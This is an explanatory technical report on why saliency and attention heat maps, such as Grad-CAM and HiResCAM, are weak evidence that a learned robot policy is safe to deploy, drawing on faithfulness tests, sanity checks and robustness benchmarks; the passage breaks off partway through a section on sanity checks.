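# Limits of saliency and attention visualisations as a safety check before deploying a learned policy

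## What a heat map of a policy shows, and what a check before deployment must establish

A policy is the learned function that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. In a robot that steers by camera, the policy is usually a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, and an engineer cannot tell from those numbers why the arm moved left rather than right. One common remedy is a saliency map, which gives each part of an input a score meant to show how much that part influenced the output. The scores make a heat map when they are laid over the camera image as colour. Saliency maps are a type of feature attribution, a group of methods that divide the credit for one output among the parts of the input.

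Robotics researchers routinely use heat maps to illustrate what a policy responds to. *Tac2Pix* (2026), on a robot hand with touch sensors, used Grad-CAM to illustrate how the policy uses touch when something blocks the camera's view. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) offers its maps as "qualitative evidence of where the policies attend", and *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) says its maps mark the image regions with more influence on the predicted action. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers studying game-playing agents typically take a single agent, draw maps for a few moments of play, and interpret them by eye. That may be enough to illustrate a paper, but a developer about to deploy a policy also wants some assurance that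 it will behave safely in conditions it has not encountered.

### A warehouse robot and its reward

Learned policies already work in warehouses. Constantin (2026), in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*, reported that the Polish firm Nomagic runs a vision-language-action model at paying customers' sites. The model is a single network that takes in images and a plain-language instruction and outputs movements. Nomagic says it roughly halved how often the robots stall and need a person.

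A simpler example is a robot arm that hangs over a bin, guided by one overhead camera. It should carry parcels from the bin to a conveyor belt and stop whenever a person reaches in. Several times a second, its policy receives an image and picks one command from a short list, such as move left, move right, lower, grip, release or stop.

In reinforcement learning the developers write no rules for this. They write a reward, say one point for each parcel that reaches the belt and minus ten if the arm moves while a hand is in the bin, and they let the arm practise. The aim is to maximise the expected return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

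$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount. Many algorithms give the network two outputs. The actor output is the policy, which assigns a probability to each action. The critic output is a value estimate, which forecasts the return from the current state. The algorithm compares the return that followed an action with the critic's forecast, then adjusts the network to make that action more probable if the return was higher than the forecast and less probable if it was lower.

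That procedure does not take into account which pixels led to an action. Suppose every worker on the test rig wore orange gloves. A policy that stops for the shape of a human hand and a policy that stops for orange would earn the same return if they chose the same actions throughout training. Orange would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts success in training but not in general. Averages also hide rare events. If a hand enters the bin once in a thousand picks, a policy that never stops for hands loses ten points in a thousand, about 1% of its reward, which few people would notice on a training curve.

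Benchmarks show that a robot policy's average success rate can hide serious weaknesses. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven vision-language-action models on simulated manipulation tasks, first undisturbed and then under 22 kinds of disturbance, from motion blur to delayed commands. Two of the models each succeeded in 95% of undisturbed episodes, but under disturbance one fell to 57.38% and the other to 49.67%. The weaker one kept less than 2% of its normal success rate when its instruction contained even a mild distraction. Developers train such models mainly on recorded demonstrations rather than by reward, but a success rate has the same limitation as a return, because it measures what the policy achieved and not what the policy relied on to achieve it.

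Heat maps are useful because they can suggest problems that an agent's score and replays don't reveal. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained an agent that beat the built-in opponent at Pong more than 95% of the time. From watching it play, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then shooting high. Their saliency maps suggested that, while lining up the shot, the agent attended to very little besides its own paddle, "not even the ball", and they concluded that it had overfitted to a fully predictable opponent. That conclusion is still a prediction about how the agent would play against a different opponent, and testing it requires a match against one.

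### Four ways to compute the scores

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 32 works that use saliency maps to explain an agent's choice of action. Fifteen rely on attention mechanisms, ten on perturbing the image and seven on gradients. The survey groups Grad-CAM with the gradient methods, although it works differently from a plain gradient.

The simplest method is the plain gradient. The developer passes an image through the network, picks one output number, such as the score for "stop", and computes its derivative with respect to every pixel, which takes one backward pass. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the original recipe for colour images, which scores each pixel by the largest absolute derivative among its red, green and blue values. The method relies on the network behaving roughly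 like a linear function close to a given image $x$, $f(x) \approx w^{T}x + b$, where the gradient gives the coefficients $w$. The map is therefore accurate for tiny changes to pixels but is not guaranteed to be accurate for large ones, such as taking off a glove. Greydanus and colleagues add that changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to make it less realistic, in ways that have no physical meaning.

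Perturbation methods make a larger change and measure the result. Early versions covered a patch of the image with a grey square and recorded how far the output moved. A grey square has edges and a colour of its own, though, and the network may respond to those. Greydanus and colleagues therefore blurred a small area around one location $(i,j)$ and compared the policy's outputs before and after:

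$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the latest frame blurred at $(i,j)$, and $\pi_u$ is the list of logits, the raw action scores that the network then turns into probabilities. They repeated this at every fifth pixel, which on an 80 by 80 frame takes 256 runs of the network instead of 6,400. The score covers the logits of all actions together, so a region can score highly because blurring it changed the logit of an action the agent was never going to take. A blur that raised every logit by the same amount would leave all the probabilities unchanged and still score above zero. Since only the latest frame changes, the map leaves out whatever the network carries in memory from earlier frames.

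Grad-CAM is the work of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It applies to networks with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter yields a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each place. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, adapted the method to an agent's actions. For an action $a$ with logit $h^a$, the weight of feature map $A^k$ is the spatial mean of the gradient of the action's score with respect to that map:

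$$\alpha_k^a = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial h^a}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The heat map is the positive part of the weighted sum of the maps:

$$L^a = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^a A^k\Big)$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. (Weitkamp and colleagues used a smoother function, ELU, in its place.)

Suppose the warehouse policy has two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.25 for the action "stop". In the cell over the worker's hand, the maps have values 3 and 2, so the cell scores 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. In a cell over a parcel, the values are 0 and 4, so the cell scores −1, and the heat map shows nothing there because the score is negative. The grid is then stretched over the whole picture. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid measured 14 by 14, which is too coarse for a hot spot to separate a glove from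 the wrist beside it.

Grad-CAM's formula can mislead a safety check in two ways. It averages the gradient over the grid, which discards where the gradient was large, so the map can highlight regions that the network does not use. It also keeps only the positive part, which removes evidence against the action. If the developer draws the map for "grip" and the hand in the bin lowers that action's score, the hand may well be blank on the map, although it is the most important thing in the image.

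Attention weights are numbers computed inside some networks that set how much each input position contributes to a weighted sum. Networks of this sort cut the image into patches. At each attention step a query, a vector computed by the network, receives a weight for every patch, the weights add up to one, and several such steps, called heads, run side by side. A heat map has to boil all this down to one number per patch. *Copper-Policy* (2026) does so by averaging over $H$ heads and $Q$ queries:

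$$m_p = \frac{1}{HQ}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} A_{hqp}$$

where $A_{hqp}$ is the weight that head $h$ and query $q$ give to patch $p$. The procedure then divides the patches by camera, enlarges each grid to the size of its image, optionally smooths it, and rescales each camera view separately so that the scores fill the whole colour range. One consequence of the rescaling is that the hottest patch from a camera that hardly matters comes out as bright as the hottest patch from a camera that dominates.

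That formula does not include an action, so for a given input the attention map is the same whether it is used to explain "stop" or "grip". The other methods start from a chosen output and trace what influenced it, whereas an attention map is computed partway through the network, and later layers may use the weighted sum or largely ignore it.

### What replaces the class

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for image classifiers, where the developer draws one map for "cat" and another for "dog". They noted that the score in the formula can be any differentiable output, not only a class score. With a policy, someone has to choose that output, and the choice changes what the map shows.

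When a policy chooses from a list of commands, developers compute the heat map for the logit of one action, usually the action taken. They use the logit because an action's probability also rises when the other actions score lower, so a map of the probability would mix evidence for stopping with evidence against gripping. Many robot policies instead output continuous quantities, such as the speed of each joint. The developer then has to pick a single number to map, perhaps the speed of the elbow, and a map for the elbow need not resemble a map for the gripper.

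The output may also be a value estimate. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the gradient of the action-value, the forecast return for taking a given action in a given state, and keeps only the top-ranked pixels. Such a map shows what influenced the forecast, but in an agent with separate actor and critic outputs, the actor picks the action. Greydanus and colleagues found that the regions most salient to the actor generally differed greatly from those most salient to the critic. On the warehouse robot, a perturbation map of the critic could highlight the worker's hand because hands tend to precede penalties, while the actor kept the arm moving. A developer who saw only that map, and did not know it came from the critic, would be falsely reassured about the actor.

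### Three claims, and the evidence each one needs

People may cite a heat map with its hot spot on the hand to support any of three claims. The single-frame claim is that the policy used this region in this frame. The reliance claim is that the policy relies on this feature in general. The safety claim is that the policy will behave safely in new conditions. People easily move from one claim to the next because the picture stays the same.

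Even the single-frame claim needs a faithful map. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network actually computes, and it is hard to establish because there is no known correct map to compare against. Wang and colleagues explain the difficulty by counting unknowns. An 84 by 84 game frame needs 7,056 scores, all derived from one network output. Some methods require the scores to add up to the output, but infinitely many sets of scores satisfy that single equation. The obvious test is to remove a supposedly important region and see whether the output falls, but removal also damages the image, and it is difficult to tell how much of the fall is due to the damage. The engineer can still check the claim roughly by blurring the hand in that one frame. If "stop" remains the top action by the same margin, the hand probably did not matter there, even if the map highlights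 it.

The reliance claim goes beyond the heat map because it covers frames that nobody has inspected and concerns a feature, while the map shows only a location. The hot region over the worker's hand contains a hand shape, an orange glove, a moving edge and a position in the bin, and the policy could depend on any of these and produce the same map. Distinguishing them requires a counterfactual test, which changes one thing in the scene, leaves the rest alone and checks whether behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. Here, the test would place a bare hand in the bin, then an orange parcel with no hand near it. Published interpretations of Atari agents' heat maps have wrongly inferred reliance on a feature from a hot region.

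Tests on a robot benchmark clearly illustrate how a heat map can highlight the right place without showing which feature the model uses there. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) added distracting objects to simulated scenes and found that the success of five models fell only slightly, which suggested that the models had learned to concentrate on the target. But when the researchers moved the target, success dropped sharply. They concluded that the models had largely memorised where the target stands. In another test they deleted the instruction, and one model's success at a set of object-handling tasks hardly changed. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with a request for the tomato sauce in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the model still tended to go for its original target. They drew no heat maps for these tests, but a map that highlighted the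 soup can under the original instruction would have looked right whether the model was following the instruction or ignoring it.

The safety claim concerns distribution shift, a difference between training conditions and conditions in use. For the warehouse robot, that could be a knocked camera mount, shinier packaging, or a site where nobody wears gloves. A policy's response to one change is a poor guide to its response to another. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), new lighting, new backgrounds and sensor noise each lowered a policy's success rate by less than two percentage points, while a changed camera position lowered it to 9.8%. Fei and colleagues tested a model that succeeded in 94.2% of normal episodes but in 6.6% when the arm started from a different pose.

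A camera heat map cannot show some of these dependences, because they do not involve the camera. Chen and colleagues tested two of them across seven models. Corrupting the reading that tells the policy where its gripper is left an average of 39% of normal success, and delaying commands left 48%.

All these figures measure whether a simulated robot finished its task, which doesn't establish whether it was safe, since an arm can fail by standing still without harming anyone. A safety claim needs to state which outcomes are unacceptable and give evidence of how often they occur. Even a well-supported claim about what the policy relies on does not establish that it is safe. A policy may depend on hands as intended and still stop too late when the arm carries a heavier parcel. Reliance on an unintended feature, such as orange gloves, may also be acceptable at a site that enforces wearing them.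 The developer needs to know what the arm does under the conditions of the site, and the direct way to learn that is to run it there or in a good imitation of the site. Chen and colleagues ran 13,200 disturbed episodes for each model, whereas a typical set of heat maps covers a few moments of play.

### Missed faults and false alarms

A heat map can still be a useful check even if it proves nothing. Its usefulness depends on how often it leads a reviewer to pass a faulty policy (a missed fault) or reject a sound one (a false alarm). In a missed fault, the reviewer might approve the policy because the hot spot is on the hand, only for the arm to later fail to stop for a bare hand. In a false alarm, a glow on the edge of the conveyor belt might lead the reviewer to suspect a shortcut when the policy is just using the edge to judge distance. False alarms take up engineering time, while missed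 faults put faulty policies on the warehouse floor, where someone may lose a hand.

How much a reassuring heat map reduces the estimated risk of a fault depends on how often faulty policies pass review and how often sound ones do. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 candidate policies have a dangerous shortcut, and that reviewers with heat maps catch half of them while rejecting a tenth of the sound ones. They pass 10 faulty policies and 72 sound ones, so a policy that passes has a 12% chance of being faulty, a modest improvement on 20%. Now suppose that faulty policies produce reassuring maps as often as sound ones do, nine times in ten. The reviewers pass 18 faulty policies and 72 sound ones, so a policy that passes still has a 20% chance of being faulty.

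A plausible heat map is therefore only weak evidence that a policy is sound unless we know how often a faulty policy would produce the same map. Measuring this requires policies whose faults are known in advance, either planted or discovered by other means, and a count of how many of them the heat maps exposed.

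## Grad-CAM highlighting image regions the network does not use

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) tests class activation mapping (CAM), the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM, without needing a known correct map. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau built an image classifier that cannot use the bottom of the picture, so any heat a map shows there is an error. An extended abstract of the paper appeared at IJCAI in 2025.

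### A classifier that cannot see the bottom of the picture

The researchers modified VGG16, a standard network in which convolutional layers feed three fully connected layers, where every input is linked to every output. In their version, the last convolutional layer produces 256 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. They set the weights linking the bottom nine rows of those maps to the next layer to zero, and kept them at zero throughout training. The rows above still draw on some pixels from lower down, because each convolution mixes in neighbouring pixels. The researchers traced the connections back to the image and found that a strip 54 pixels high, out of 224, cannot influence the output, which is 24% of the picture.

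The masked network still worked as a classifier. Its top prediction was correct 66.5% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask.

The researchers then made two sets of 100 test images, each image with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the hidden strip. For one set they joined the top of one photograph to the bottom of another. For the other they asked an image generator for one animal stacked on top of another. They drew heat maps for the network's predicted class and measured the heat in the hidden strip:

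$$\mu = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{hidden}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the heat map at full image size, $\Lambda_{\text{hidden}}$ is the part over the hidden strip, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared heat values. A correct map scores 0. A map with the same heat everywhere scores about 0.49, the square root of 24%. The table gives the average score for each method, multiplied by 100.

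| Method | How it weights a feature map | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of the positive gradients, rescaled using higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGradCAM | Average gradient, with more active cells counting for more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| ScoreCAM | Output when the feature map acts as a mask on the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
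| AblationCAM | Fall in the output without the feature map | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Weights tuned to raise the output on a masked image | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | Main pattern across the feature maps, regardless of the output | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient at each position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Seven of the eight methods assigned heat to the part of the image hidden from the network. Grad-CAM's error was moderate on average, since a map that scores 22.7 has about 5% of its squared heat in the hidden strip. But the standard deviation on the joined photographs was 13.4, so some maps were much worse. Taimeskhanov and colleagues report averages but not how many maps had the error, so their figures measure its strength better than its frequency.

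The set-up is artificial, because ordinary networks rarely ignore a region completely and the researchers deliberately put an animal in the strip. Still, a reviewer of the warehouse robot would need to know if the network ignored a region containing a recognisable object.

### One weight for a whole feature map

The error comes from the averaging step in Grad-CAM, which multiplies every cell of a feature map by the same number, the mean gradient. A small example shows how this can go wrong. Take a network with one feature map $A$ of 2 by 2 cells, and let $G$ hold the gradient of the score for "stop" at each cell:

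$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The mean gradient is $(-1 + 0 + 0 + 3)/4 = 0.5$. Grad-CAM multiplies $A$ by 0.5, which gives 2 at the top left and 1 at the bottom right. The map therefore peaks at the top left.

Suppose the output layer is linear, meaning that it multiplies each cell by a fixed weight and adds the results. The gradients are then those weights, and the true contributions are $4 \times (-1) = -4$ at the top left and $2 \times 3 = 6$ at the bottom right. Ignoring any constant term, the score for "stop" is 2. It would fall to −4 without the bottom-right cell. Grad-CAM puts its hot spot on the top-left cell, which is the strongest evidence against stopping, since removing it would raise the score to 6.

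A variation on the example is more worrying for a safety check. Suppose the feature map responds to hands, and the warehouse policy has learned to stop only for hands at the bottom right of the bin, because workers on the test rig always reached in from that side. A hand now appears at the top left:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

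The mean gradient is 0.75, so Grad-CAM gives the hand a score of 3 and everything else zero. The heat map therefore highlights only the hand, even though the hand adds nothing to the score for "stop". The mean is above zero because of gradients in a part of the image that doesn't contain the hand.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that this happens on average in a simple untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, then a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small block, then one linear output layer whose weights for the lower half of the image are zero. The filters and the remaining weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score at position $(i,j)$ satisfies

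$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \;\geq\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}} \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}} \; \frac{\tau^2}{hw} \, \lVert \mathbf{m} \rVert_2$$

where $\mathbf{m}$ is the patch of image under the filters at that position, and the feature maps measure $h$ by $w$ before pooling and $h'$ by $w'$ after it. The bound is above zero wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the half that the network cannot use. The reason is fairly simple. With random weights, the weighted sum of feature maps is as likely to be negative as positive, but ReLU replaces the negative sums with zero, and the average of what remains has to be positive.

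The theorem covers untrained networks with a single linear layer after the convolution. The VGG16 experiment shows that the problem can persist after training in a realistic network.

### HiResCAM and its guarantee

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, had already identified the averaging step as a flaw and proposed a replacement. HiResCAM keeps the separate gradients and multiplies them by the feature map position by position:

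$$L^a_{\text{HiRes}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial h^a}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k\Big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for that position-by-position product. In the first example, HiResCAM gives −4 and 6, so only the bottom-right cell is highlighted after ReLU. In the second, it correctly gives zero everywhere.

HiResCAM is guaranteed to highlight only locations that raised the score, provided that the developer computes the map at the last convolutional layer and exactly one fully connected layer lies between that layer and the output. Each product of a gradient and an activation is then one of the terms that the network adds up to get its score.

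Some networks, including standard ResNets and DenseNets, average each feature map to a single number (global average pooling) and pass those numbers to one fully connected layer. Every position in a feature map then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses no information and the two methods produce identical maps. Neither method has a guarantee for a network that ends in two or more fully connected layers, because the gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and a large change can switch units in the middle layers on or off.

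The masked VGG16 has three such layers, so the guarantee does not apply to it. HiResCAM scored zero there because the gradients in the masked rows are zero. But it also left out pixels that could affect the output. The masked rows make up nine of the grid's fourteen, so when HiResCAM enlarged the grid, it left the bottom 61% of the picture blank, although only 24% of the picture was unable to affect the output.

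Grad-CAM has the same problem with coarse grids. Both methods enlarge the grid as if each cell depended only on the square of pixels beneath it, but a cell in a deep layer depends on a much wider area. A highlighted cell beside the worker's hand may be responding to the hand, and a blank cell over the hand doesn't show that the policy ignored it.

Like Grad-CAM, HiResCAM applies a final ReLU, which hides evidence against an action, including the −4 in the first example. A developer can show this evidence by leaving out the ReLU and using a second colour for negative scores.

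Draelos and Carin tested Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on photographs of 20 kinds of object, using two networks that met the conditions for HiResCAM's guarantee. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for every kind of object. HiResCAM's error was zero, as the proof guarantees. They also applied both methods to a model that detects abnormalities in chest scans. In some scans, Grad-CAM made it seem that the model had used the heart or the body wall to detect lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. An engineer who trusted the Grad-CAM map would have rejected the model for a fault that, according to HiResCAM, it did not have.

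### Two robot arms

All of these tests used image classifiers. Grad-CAM has also had mixed results on robot policies, but this evidence is less exact because nobody knew in advance which regions it should highlight. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, 2019) trained policies for two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, to reach for a red ball. Their network has two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer, a memory layer and another fully connected layer, so HiResCAM's guarantee would not cover it.

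For Fetch, the researchers drew Grad-CAM maps for each direction of movement (up and down, left and right, forward and back). They found it was not always clear how to interpret the maps. One possible reason they gave is that such methods mix positive and negative contributions to the output.

They also tried integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, and occlusion, the perturbation method that covers part of the image. They wrote that occlusion "subjectively works best overall" and used it alone for the rest of their analysis. They were judging which maps were easiest to read, which doesn't show that the maps were accurate.

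The researchers first had to change their occlusion method, because when they covered a spot with a blur, some policies seemed to respond to the blur as if it were the ball. They replaced the blur with a patch from the average of many camera frames, which is closer to what the policy would normally see if nothing were there.

Even then, the maps did not always match behaviour. The researchers placed a red cube in the scene, with the same width and colour as the ball. Jaco policies trained without randomised colours and textures succeeded 99.5% of the time before the cube was added. With the cube, success fell to 27.4% for policies that had only the camera and to 25.8% for those that also received readings from the arm's joints. The occlusion map for the camera-only policy showed a lot of saliency on the cube. The map for the other policy showed very little, so a reviewer who relied on it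 would have missed a serious weakness.

Among policies trained with randomised colours and textures on the Fetch robot, the Grad-CAM map highlighted the cube for the type whose success rate fell by about 3 percentage points, but not for the type whose success rate fell by 7. Sampling may explain part of this mismatch, because the maps came from the best training run of each type, while the success rates were averaged over all runs. Dai and colleagues concluded that saliency maps should not be the only tool for analysing a policy.

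### Blank and misplaced maps in wafer inspection

A more recent case, from factory inspection, includes measurements. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained networks to classify silicon wafer maps, which are 64 by 64 images that mark which chips failed. The nine classes include a ring around the edge, a cluster in the centre and no pattern.

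On a correctly classified wafer with a central cluster, Grad-CAM produced an almost completely dark map for a ResNet18 with extra attention modules. The weighted sum had almost no positive values, so ReLU set nearly all of the map to zero, although the network had clearly used something to get the right answer. For DenseNet121, Grad-CAM put the hot spot in the lower left corner, far from the cluster, while occlusion highlighted the centre.

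Across all nine classes, the ResNet18 maps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner, whatever the wafer looked like. A faithfulness test set pixels to zero, hottest first, and tracked the probability of the predicted class. The area under the probability curve is small if the map has found the pixels that matter. Grad-CAM scored 0.486 on ResNet18 and 0.544 on DenseNet121, while removing pixels in random order scored 0.498 and 0.508, so Grad-CAM was about as informative as chance. RISE, a method that tests thousands of randomly masked copies of the image, scored 0.091 and 0.130, which shows that the images did contain pixels that mattered to the predictions.

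The coarseness of the heatmap seems a more likely cause here than gradient averaging or the final ReLU. The standard versions of both networks shrink an image 32-fold, which would reduce a 64 by 64 wafer map to a 2 by 2 grid. All four cells would then meet at the centre of the wafer, and a hot spot could do little more than indicate a quadrant. Averaging the gradients is probably not the main cause, because networks of both types normally end in global average pooling. Removing the final ReLU hardly changed how the networks ranked in pilot checks, so the ReLU does not explain the problem either.

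When Jia and colleagues blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero, Grad-CAM on ResNet18 moved from third place to first among the four combinations of network and method they compared. On 256 by 256 photographs of manufactured products, Grad-CAM also beat RISE on the same deletion test, scoring 0.413 to RISE's 0.886 on ResNet18 and 0.671 to 0.938 on DenseNet121. Larger images give Grad-CAM a finer grid, but these networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet, and the researchers trained each of them only once for this comparison. A good result for Grad-CAM on one task is therefore weak evidence about how it will perform on another, even with the same type of network.

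### What Grad-CAM still does well

Grad-CAM needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas RISE took 4,000 runs per image in the wafer study. Grad-CAM can also produce a separate map for each action, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that it passes the randomisation test, which checks whether a map changes when the network's weights change. It is therefore a reasonable way to get ideas about what a policy might be using, provided that someone then tests them.

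Grad-CAM is accurate, at the resolution of its grid, for a network that ends in global average pooling and one fully connected layer. Draelos and Carin recommend designing the network so that its maps are accurate when an application needs trustworthy explanations. That advice may suit a classifier better than a robot, because averaging over a feature map discards much of the information about where things are, which a robot arm needs to locate a parcel.

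Grad-CAM is also good at covering objects. In Draelos and Carin's experiments, its maps overlapped slightly more with the objects' outlines than HiResCAM's did, by 31.8% to 29.1% on one network and 29.4% to 28.9% on the other. They also showed 250 pairs of maps to paid online raters, who for most kinds of object more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be focused on the object. When the object was a person, they favoured Grad-CAM by 65% to 22%. This helps someone who wants to outline objects automatically, but it is a drawback in a safety review, because the map that fits the worker's hand more closely may be the less accurate account of what the policy computed.

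## Heat maps drawn from networks with random weights

If a heat map explains what a network has learned, the map should change when the network loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The first test replaces the trained weights with random numbers. The researchers randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output layer back to the input, and drew a new map after each step until no trained weights were left. They also randomised single layers while keeping the others trained. A network with random weights has no learned behaviour to explain, so a method that depends on what the network learned should give a very different map. If the map hardly changes, it can't help a developer find a fault in what the network learned.

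For the second test, the researchers trained one network normally and another on the same images with randomly shuffled labels, until the second network matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of its training images. It could only do this by memorising, and on new images it did no better than guessing. A map that reflects the link between images and labels should differ between the two networks.

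The weight test works on any policy, but the label test is harder to transfer because a policy trained by reward has no labels to shuffle. For a policy trained on demonstrations, a developer could shuffle the recorded actions among the camera frames.

### Which methods passed

For the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and randomised its weights in 17 stages. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They ran the label test only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

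They compared maps by eye and with several measures. Spearman rank correlation puts the pixels in order of their scores and checks whether two maps agree on the order. The researchers calculated it once with the signs of the scores and once without. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps, and a third measure compares the directions of the edges in them. This is what happened to each method in the weight test:

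| Method | How it makes a map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Derivative of the output for each pixel | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps weighted by their average gradients | Map changed |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs changed, but the object's outline remained |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients summed along a path from a reference image, then multiplied by the difference from that image | Signs changed, but the object's outline remained |
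| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation, pixel by pixel | Almost no change |

Grad-CAM passed the random-weights test, but Guided Grad-CAM failed it. Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, and that detail remained after the network's weights were replaced with random ones. Because the names are so similar, a developer who has read that Grad-CAM passed needs to know which of the two methods their software uses.

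Even plain Grad-CAM did not pass when similarity was measured by SSIM. Its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two guided methods. This may be a weakness of the measure, since the researchers used a five-pixel window, and Grad-CAM's coarse grid produces maps so smooth that small patches look much alike.

The label test gave similar results. Plain gradients changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's maps became more broken up. Guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly but still had positive scores over most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake the integrated-gradients map of a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate explanation.

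Guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate a child's age from skeletal X-rays and for a copy of that network with entirely random weights.

### Why an untrained network can produce a convincing map

The outline survives in gradient × input because the formula multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness. Suppose four pixels in a row from the warehouse camera, two of dark bin and two of hand, have brightness 0, 0, 5 and 4. If the trained policy's gradients are 1, 2, 3 and −1, the map is 0, 0, 15 and −4. Random gradients of 2, −1, −2 and 1 give 0, 0, −10 and 4. Both maps put all the heat on the hand, because the bin pixels have zero brightness. The maps rank the pixels identically by absolute value, but in opposite order when the signs are kept. Over many pixels with random signs, the signed correlation would be close to zero. A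 developer whose software colours the map by absolute value would therefore see the hand highlighted even if the policy's weights were random.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, confirmed that integrated gradients maps kept their structure under randomisation because the method multiplies by the input. When they left the multiplication out, the maps of an Inception network looked random from about the third randomised layer, and SSIM fell to roughly half. On a language model that classified film reviews, the maps changed under randomisation with or without the multiplication. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend drawing maps both ways to see how much of the pattern comes from the input.

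Outlines can also appear without any multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient of its output $f$ at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{m=-1}^{1}\sum_{n=-1}^{1} a_{i+m,\,j+n}\, w_{mn}$$

where $w$ holds the filter's nine weights and $a$ is 1 where the ReLU passes a value on and 0 where it blocks it. In a uniform area, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and so does the gradient. The edges therefore show up even if the weights are random. An edge detector, which involves no training at all, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

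### Pictures with two objects

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task and the images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of the trained network should highlight the digit, and a correct map of an untrained network might too. The two maps would then look alike even if the method were perfect. They suspected a similar problem with ImageNet, where the labelled object is usually alone and centred.

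They described this as confounding. The task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which pictures the researcher draws maps for. To isolate the effect of the weights on the map for an image $x$, they averaged over possible tasks $t$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t \mid X=x)$$

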